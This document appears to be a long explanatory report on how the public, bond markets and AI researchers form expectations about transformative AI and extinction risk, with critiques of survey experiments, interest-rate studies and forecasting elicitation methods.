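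The significance labels in the table are corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the expected impact of immediate harms. This fall narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear among the 4,800 participants in the third round.

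The increase in the first row is real but small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the correction. The meaning of the increase is also unclear, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone who had come to see extinction as possible, but no more probable than before, could reasonably give a higher rating. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

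*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey experiment cannot settle that part of the complaint, since a person can worry about two issues at once even when those issues compete for limited space in the news.

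### Nearer and later dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing work to AI if they hear that it will happen soon. Their experiment involved 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with only the date differing between groups (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group got no date.

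The nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to the abstract in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published by Menon's university, UC Merced. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three groups given dates were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were the same. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls this increase modest and adds that the dates did not meaningfully affect when people expected jobs to disappear.

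When the researchers looked at each date separately, only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. They suggest that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, which is plausible because a forecast people don't believe gives them no reason to worry. But a respondent who was 50 at the time will be 86 in 2060, so if she was thinking of her own job, the date should have reassured her. Perhaps any mention of automation raises worry a little, and the increase in the 2060 group reached statistical significance by chance.

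Reading what experts supposedly predicted barely changed the dates participants gave. They may have distrusted the experts, or they may have accepted the forecast for AI but thought employers would take much longer to act on it.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) studied German employers with a design that makes it easier to see how far people follow experts. Employers first estimated how far machines could take over the work of tax clerks, tax advisers and similar occupations. They then saw their estimates next to those of Germany's Institute for Employment Research and could revise their own. To take an invented example, an employer who said 40%, saw an expert figure of 80% and moved to 50% would have closed a quarter of the gap. An employer who closed the whole gap might still keep hiring clerks, because the expert figures describe what technology could do, not whether firms will adopt it.

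### Half an hour with ChatGPT

People who discount what experts say might still believe what they see for themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complex document. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The whole survey took a median of 28 minutes.

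Before collecting data, Haslberger and colleagues predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI. Instead, the ChatGPT group felt no more at risk than the control group. ChatGPT users were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to restrict it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found the tool useful began to think about others who might lose out. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested.

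This experiment is the closest thing to a randomised demonstration of AI, but it is more than three years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models could easily change the result, because an agent that finishes a whole job unaided might be less reassuring than a chatbot that helps with an email and leaves its user in charge. All the participants also had ChatGPT accounts before the experiment, which for many of them only added half an hour to their experience with chatbots. People who had avoided chatbots might have reacted differently.

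### Exponential growth bias

Some people may expect little from AI because they underestimate how fast a steadily doubling quantity grows. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". People see the first increase and assume that later ones will be the same size.

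A quantity that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years, growing to 2⁶ = 64 times its starting value. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months and assumes it will keep rising by 1 every four months would expect it to reach 7 after two years.

| Months | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
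| Repeating the first step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The two forecasts are still close after eight months, but after two years one is nine times the other. A person with this bias can therefore make good short-term forecasts but very inaccurate long-term ones.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) summarises the classic experiments by Wagenaar and his colleagues, in which people underestimated the growth of both abstract numbers and duckweed spreading across a pond. Giving people more data points did not improve their forecasts. Later researchers found the bias even when they paid participants for correct answers, and among people with more mathematical training. The people who understood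 exponential growth least were especially confident.

Lammers and colleagues tested corrections in three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46% on average.

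In the second study, a random group first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine linear growth and that cases kept doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve, though still too flat. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. One group made four intermediate guesses at three-day intervals, while the other guessed only the final number. The first group's final estimates were about 2.7 times as large as the second's.

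Both corrections also increased support for social distancing by more than chance would explain, but Lammers and colleagues do not say by how much. They measured support in the same session.

Warning people about the bias may not be enough. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% to 91% of participants asked to estimate case numbers believed that other people would guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Stating growth as a doubling time worked better than stating it as a daily percentage. METR already reports AI progress as doubling times, which is probably the right choice.

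Growth bias may explain part of the caution of LEAP's public respondents, but something else must explain the rest. They expected the record length of software task that AI can manage to rise from an hour and a half in April 2026 to three hours by the end of the year, but did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2037. Even if the record kept rising by only the same amount every eight months or so, it would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029.

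The pandemic result is also hard to transfer to AI because nobody agrees on which AI forecast is correct. Lammers and colleagues could compare participants' guesses about past cases with actual counts, but even in the pandemic, steady doubling was a poor guide to future cases. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the whole population would have caught the virus by early May. This did not happen because people stayed at home and governments closed schools and shops. Someone who had not learned to extrapolate the doubling might have been closer to the truth in May than someone who had.

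AI progress could slow for lack of chips, money or permission, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. An experimenter who "corrects" people's forecasts by telling them that the length of tasks AI can complete will double every four months presents a contested prediction as arithmetic. It would be better to ask people how long the tasks would be in two years if that doubling continued, and then how likely they think it is to continue. If the tasks now take an hour and a half, the correct answer to the first question is 96 hours. Someone who answers 96 hours and gives it a 10% chance doubts the trend but has no growth bias, while someone who answers 10 hours has the bias, however much faith she has in AI.

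### Outside the survey

Most of these participants saw the message once, for between a minute and half an hour, and answered questions immediately afterwards. Some effects can last for days. In an experiment that began in February 2023, about 1,500 American online workers were paid to sort expert comments about either AI or fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked for their views on letting algorithms make government decisions. Those who had read favourable comments about AI were still slightly more supportive. Working for an algorithm instead of a human manager did not change people's policy views, although it made them less satisfied and less diligent. A week is still short compared with the years over which people form expectations.

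Survey participants can also say they are more worried about their jobs without retraining, saving more or voting differently. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to measure one such action. They would show 1,500 people a video on how technology replaces workers, a video on how it makes workers more productive, or an unrelated one, and then record who opted in to learning new skills. If the first video increases worry but not opt-ins, that would suggest the worry is shallow.

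News can change the effect of any of these messages. When Menon and Zhang's participants read that AI might replace them in 2026, that date was two years away and the best models were far weaker than today's. People reading a similar forecast for 2030 today would have heard the heads of AI companies call for slower development, and might find the forecast much easier to believe. News also reaches control groups. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines in the experiment but had already had more than a year of ChatGPT coverage, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many. Someone who had never heard that AI might be dangerous could react far more strongly, but it would now be hard to find enough such people for an experiment.

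## What use of AI and bond prices reveal about expectations

People can tell a pollster that AI will remake society and then carry on as before, so what they do with their time and money is a useful check on what they say, but only if the behaviour depends on what they expect. Expectations have very little effect on whether someone opens a chatbot, and a good deal more on whether they buy a 30-year bond.

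### Who uses AI

In February 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter used one daily, and 38% of employed adults used one for tasks at work. People can report whether they use ChatGPT more reliably than they can forecast 2040, though these are still survey answers. Pew also found that 60% read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% of adults read these summaries but don't use chatbots. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked about AI in general and found that 62% used it in their personal lives at least occasionally in November 2025.

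This shows that many people find AI useful now, often for free, but it is weak evidence of how much change they expect from AI. The most common purpose in Pew's survey was searching for information (42%), which only requires thinking that a chatbot sometimes works better than a search engine. Ruth, the invented pharmacist, uses a chatbot most days without expecting upheaval. Non-users' expectations are just as hard to infer, since someone may avoid chatbots because she thinks they are toys or because she thinks they are dangerous.

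### Whether people judge AI by its weaker versions

AI enthusiasts often say that the public underrates AI because most people have only tried a free chatbot, seen it make a silly mistake and lost interest. This can be true only if most people don't use the strongest models and using those models raises expectations.

Most people probably don't use the strongest models. The very low figures for use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models predate GPT-5, so they are out of date. Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude, but these figures don't show how many use the strongest models, because a ChatGPT user may be on the free version or pay for the best one.

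The idea that using AI raises expectations has less support. NORC asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better, make it worse, or not make much difference over the next 20 years.

| Personal use of AI, November 2025 | Better | Not much difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 66% | 3% | 31% |
| Weekly | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Occasional | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| Never | 19% | 16% | 65% |

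The middle column comes closest to measuring how much change people expect. People who never used AI were about five times as likely as daily users to expect little difference, but 84% of those who never used it still expected a difference. AI use is associated with a large gap in whether people think the change will be good, and a much smaller gap in whether they expect any change.

Using AI may not cause even that smaller gap, because people who expect nothing from a technology have little reason to try it. Users also differ from non-users in other ways, including education. In NORC's survey, 78% of graduates used AI in their personal lives, against 50% of people with no more than a high school education. The British experiment with ChatGPT avoided these problems by assigning use at random, but it did not include a question about magnitude.

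LEAP's results also count somewhat against the claim, because its public respondents see current figures and still expect less than experts do. Reading a number may, however, be less persuasive than watching an agent finish a day's work in an hour. A better test would give a random half of a sample the strongest available agent for a month, then ask everyone to divide 100% among the levels of Silver's scale.

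### Why expected transformation should raise interest rates

A bond is a promise to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. If a bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $74 today, the buyer earns about 3% a year, which is its yield. If the price rises to $78, the yield falls to about 2.5%. The real interest rate is the yield after inflation, and investors can observe it fairly directly from government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

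Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that these rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will make everyone rich or kill everyone. They start from a standard formula in economics:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer having something this year to having it next year. Aversion to uneven consumption is how strongly they dislike being poor at one time and rich at another. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and aversion at 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. With an aversion of 2, also a common assumption, the rates would be 5% and 21%.

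People who expect to be much richer have less need to save. Someone whose income grows by 10% a year will earn 2.6 times as much after a decade, so an extra $100 is worth more to her now than it will be then. She would like to borrow, or at least save less. If everyone feels the same way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to find lenders.

Expecting extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people are more impatient to spend their money if they may not be alive to spend it later. In the forum post where they first made the argument, Chow and colleagues imagine a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. A lender would then have to charge 100% interest to break even on average. High real rates would therefore not show which of the two outcomes investors expected.

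At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues put researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI timelines into a fuller version of the formula. The model gave a 30-year rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. They concluded that investors gave very low odds to transformative AI within ten years, and probably not high odds within 30 to 50.

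The conclusion about ten years is stronger than the one about 30, because distant possibilities have surprisingly little effect on interest rates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that money will be useless in 30 years, because everyone is dead or has everything they want. A 30-year bond should then be worth half as much as otherwise, which raises its annual yield by only about 2.4 percentage points. Long-term real rates rose by about two points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks were more likely causes than AI. So investors could expect drastic change in the 2050s even when real rates look ordinary.

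Using the formula also requires evidence that interest rates follow expected growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, along with professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But expected growth in those countries was never close to 30%, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

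### How bond yields moved when new models came out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so another approach is to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this using the release dates of major models. The first version covered 15 dates, according to an MIT Sloan article that mistakenly says bond prices fell (yields fell, so prices rose). A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

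Yields on long-term government bonds fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often see models early. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were releases. After adjusting for the many maturities they tested, they found that chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time when they looked at 30.

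They then used the forecasting website Metaculus to see which releases had been good news about the pace of progress. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly around those. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13, when forecasters moved the date later.

Yields fell on good news about AI, although under the formula they should rise. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi read this as a sign that investors had come to expect slower growth in consumption, a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity, or both. In their revised paper, they estimate the drop per release at 0.049 points in expected annual growth or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

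Those numbers are hard to believe when added up. Thirty releases would take 1.47 points off annual growth, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. If the change was instead in the yearly chance of extreme outcomes, that chance fell by 2.93 points, so it must have started at least that high. A yearly chance of 2.93% amounts to a 59% chance over 30 years. By the simple formula, it would also have added nearly three points to a real rate that ended 2022 at only 1.6%.

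Andrews and Farboodi also find the estimates surprisingly large, and they now conclude more modestly that investors take seriously the possibility of economy-wide effects from AI. Even this conclusion is weaker evidence about the size of those effects than it seems, because Andrews and Farboodi count AI as transformative if it has a large and sustained impact on living standards. A technology as important as the internet might meet that definition.

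Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models, including 23 that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all the models, the effect was close to zero. Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both kinds of release, so beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive do not explain the difference. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date forward and releases that pushed it back, which casts some doubt on the split between 17 and 13 releases. Yields may respond differently to open models because investors expect them to spread the gains more widely, or the release dates may coincide with other news.

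Falling yields could also be a sign of optimism. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that growth makes government debt safer. If productivity growth were a tenth of a percentage point slower each year for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so good news about AI could lead investors to accept a lower yield. If this were the main cause, insurance against an American default should get cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price.

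### Objections to reading beliefs from interest rates

A commenter on the original forum post by Chow and colleagues objected that prices only combine traders' views, and that hardly any traders think about transformative AI. Another wrote that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, uses the firm's money to make multi-year bets on interest rates. Chow and colleagues reply that ignoring AI would be very expensive. They estimate that if real rates should be three percentage points higher, investors who bet on a rise could share at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone.

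An investor who is right about AI may have little reason to bet on it, because she might wait ten years for her winnings and get them just as money stops mattering. Chow and colleagues suggest that she could instead borrow at low interest rates and spend the money now, which would benefit her even if other investors never came to agree. That is sound advice for her, but a few people borrowing against their houses will not move a $17 trillion market. The objection seems to deserve some weight for 2022, but less after three years of constant AI coverage in the financial news.

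The gains from AI may also go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues' simple formula would give an interest rate of 12% at 11% growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, wealth in Maresca's model shifts towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to get poorer, so they save more.

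Chow and colleagues had anticipated something like this, and answered that investors count in proportion to their wealth, so a newly rich elite's desire to spend would dominate. But rich households tend to save a larger share of what they have, and their savings could push rates down. Weighting by wealth also means that a member of the public with no investments has no influence on bond prices, and someone with a pension has influence only through the fund's manager. Bond prices therefore can't show whether LEAP's public respondents believe their cautious forecasts.

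Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save in case things go badly. Someone with the impatience and risk aversion that Chow and colleagues assume will want about 6% interest if she is sure that her income will grow by 5% next year. If she instead sees even odds of a 30% rise and a 20% fall, her average expected growth is still 5%, but she will lend at almost zero interest because the money would help her so much in the bad case. For the same reason, the risk of a catastrophe that left survivors poor would lower rates, and only the risk of one that left nobody to spend the savings would clearly raise them.

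Chow and colleagues tested a milder version of this worry by adding a 20% chance that the economy stagnates by 2053. Cotra's timelines still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 points. But stagnation is much less frightening than losing a fifth of one's income. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that uncertainty explains very little of the fall in yields around model releases, but this estimate comes from the same simple model that produced the implausible totals.

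Companies' spending suggests much higher expectations than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. It argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The paper's model, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, implies that high economic growth is expected but very uncertain. If bond investors hold similar views, interest rates can be low despite enormous spending on data centres, because expected growth raises rates but uncertainty lowers them.

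## Asking forecasters for probabilities that cannot be checked soon

Elicitation means asking people directly what odds they give to AGI or human extinction, instead of inferring their expectations from bond yields. Researchers have to define the event, decide how to settle the question later, choose whether to ask for a date or a probability, and combine the answers. Small choices in these steps can move the result by decades. Researchers who ask about 2100 can't find out within days that they made a bad choice, as a weather forecaster can.

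### Defining the event

In the autumn of 2026, several AI researchers publicly gave odds of human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a more than 10% chance within the next decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave about 50% but no date.

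One person could hold all three views, although Williams sounds the most pessimistic. Suppose this person sees only a 10% chance that AI companies will face neither regulation nor a slowdown. The 70% then adds 7 percentage points to this person's overall estimate of the chance of extinction within three years, which is compatible with 12% within a decade and 50% eventually.

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI was much more specific. Its definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in law, accounting and programming but not in air traffic control would not count. A system that its developer kept to itself would not count either. The definition also fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, so the standard does not rise if professionals get better with AI's help.

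With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews in early October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, and 22.3% said it already existed. The poll is small, and its respondents may differ from LEAP's. But LEAP's median expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. The two groups seem unlikely to disagree that much about what current models can do, so the definition probably explains a good part of the difference.

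LEAP first asked whether AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when AGI will arrive, assuming it does so before 2100, so readers have to multiply each of these conditional probabilities by 80% to get the overall chance.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
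| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall chance of AGI to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065. By these forecasts, AGI therefore becomes as likely as not around 2057, later than the Forecasting Research Institute's headline year of 2050.

Since the medians may come from different people, these figures are only approximate. Three invented forecasters show how far off the result can be:

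| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Carla | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 20%. Researchers can avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

### Deciding how to settle the question

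LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and adds prizes for accuracy. Such prizes encourage honesty only if the scoring formula rewards it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a natural formula that does not, in which a forecaster's score is simply the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she instead claims to be certain that it will happen, she can expect 0.7, so the formula rewards exaggeration.

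The Brier score, where lower is better, does not have this flaw. If she honestly reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while claiming certainty gives her 0.30. Forecasters call a formula "proper" if it gives the honest answer the best expected score. But even a proper formula can't be applied until the outcome is known, and few people will adjust their answers today for a prize awarded in 2100.

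One way to reward forecasts that cannot be checked soon is reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for accurately predicting one another's judgments. They can be paid as soon as all the answers are in. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends the method and argues that even modest gains in accuracy, limited to the next one to five years, would be worth a great many lives. The hope is that a forecaster who expects her peers to think carefully will predict their answers by working out the most accurate answer she can. But if she thinks they share a mistake, she has a financial incentive to repeat it.

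Intersubjective resolution also relies on other people's judgment, but that judgment comes later, in this case when a majority of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists. A careful forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive should therefore still give a low probability if she thinks panelists will keep finding reasons to deny it. She would also have to guess who will be on the panel in the 2090s.

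An early LEAP question shows how easily this method can confuse people. In 2025, respondents read about three possible futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, AI is merely a capable assistant in the slow future, and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. Respondents then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

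A share of panelists is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI will advance so fast that 90% of panelists choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that only 10% of them do. Her chance of a "rapid" majority is 30%. But the question asks for one share, and she expects either 90% or 10%. The mean of her forecast is

(0.3 × 90%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 34%

Her median is 10%, because she thinks the share is more likely than not to be 10%. Her best answer is 34% if LEAP's researchers score by squared error and 10% if they score by absolute error. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who explained the problem in detail, reports that LEAP used squared error, but few respondents will have worked out the best answer in the middle of a long survey.

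A reader also cannot infer from the answer what a forecaster believes. Another forecaster might be certain that exactly 34% of the panel will choose "rapid". He would give the same answer as the first forecaster, although he sees no chance of a "rapid" majority.

Even if LEAP had asked for the probability of a majority verdict, the answer could differ from the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome itself. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The forecaster expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time if it does not. The forecaster's probability of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

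Murphy and colleagues at LEAP corrected the paper and their forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The paper now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". This describes the question accurately, but respondents may not have understood it that way. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster said he had misread it, and the researchers themselves had described it incorrectly in two different ways.

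Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, defended asking about the panel. He argued that a stubborn man called Bob might say "rapid" whatever happens, but Bob's prediction of what his peers will say could still be useful, and researchers can score it. titotal answered that a single question cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel, and suggested asking both how likely rapid progress is and what the panel will conclude. That seems right, and it would add only a minute or two to the survey. Karger is also right that the error does little damage to the rest of the paper, which relies on many other questions.

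The forum member who first noticed the error also pointed out that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose, and the label "slow" may have led others to expect more progress.

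LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is better in this respect. Respondents gave the probability of a single event, a majority verdict by the panel, so they did not have to combine two possible futures into one share. They still had to predict how the panel would judge as well as what would happen with AI.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

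A random half of the participants gave the probability of this within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put even odds 34 years away, and the second put them 17 years away. Because the groups were assigned at random, the wording must have caused most of that gap. Perhaps someone without a firm view spreads her probability over whatever periods she sees, so the 50-year option makes her forecast later. If she is asked how many years away even odds are, she might just pick a round number such as 20.

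Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
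| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions were about what machines could do, not about whether employers would use them. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are far apart, but differences between the two versions may have mattered. People who answered about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines would take over, which would bring the hardest cases to mind. Only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

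The date for tasks moved five years closer between the two surveys, but the choice of question made ten times as much difference, so it would be a mistake to treat 2042 as what AI researchers believe. The trend is more trustworthy, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same and both dates moved earlier. In 2023, even the half of participants who gave the later dates for tasks expected a shorter wait (34 years) than all participants together had in 2022 (37 years).

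The two formats can also produce contradictory answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about whether AI will ever feel or perceive anything. Members of the public who were asked about fixed dates gave a median 60% chance that it would by 2100, but those asked about fixed probabilities expected the chance to reach 90% by 2075.

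The second group could not answer "never". This matters because the public's median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%, and someone with that view cannot truthfully name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have it. LEAP's two-step question about AGI avoids this problem by letting respondents say whether they doubt AGI will ever arrive before they give a year. Wording doesn't always shift the central forecast as much as it did for AI Impacts. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median dates in the two formats did not differ significantly.

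The most extreme case concerns very small probabilities. In a survey that the institute behind LEAP published in 2023, people who stated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others stated it as "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like the smallest ordinary answer, while a list of rare events may lead people to give tiny numbers. Most respondents had probably never formed a view precise enough to produce similar answers in both formats.

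### Combining the answers

Respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a mean probability of 18.3% that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10%. The mean was higher because about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

The median doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the underlying change in opinion may be small. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half of them give at least 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question. A shift of a few per cent of respondents might have been enough to double the median.

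The result also depends on who answered. According to Portfolio, 10% of the invited researchers responded, and AI Impacts thinks the sample underrepresents the leading companies, whose staff publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

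Averaging many answers improves a forecast when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It helps little when everyone has learned from the same source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' extinction question. The models' estimate of 10% matches the researchers' latest median, but Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating published expert polls from their training data. If so, the agreement among them adds little evidence that the estimate is right. The same problem affects people who read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues, though to a lesser degree.

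A single combined number also doesn't show whether experts disagree or are all equally unsure. The median probability LEAP's experts gave that AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

For quantities such as work hours, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's low, middle and high estimates and average everyone's curves. They can then divide the total variation into two parts:

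total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to assist 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their central forecasts are each 10 points from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 225, with 56% coming from the forecasters' own uncertainty and 44% from their disagreement.

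Across LEAP's questions of this kind, the split between experts' own doubt and disagreement among them is almost even (49% to 51%), but it depends on how far ahead they look. Doubt's share fell from 65% for work hours in 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the standard deviation of the combined forecast grew from 5.7 points to 22. Experts are less sure about more distant years, but their disagreement grows even faster than their doubt.

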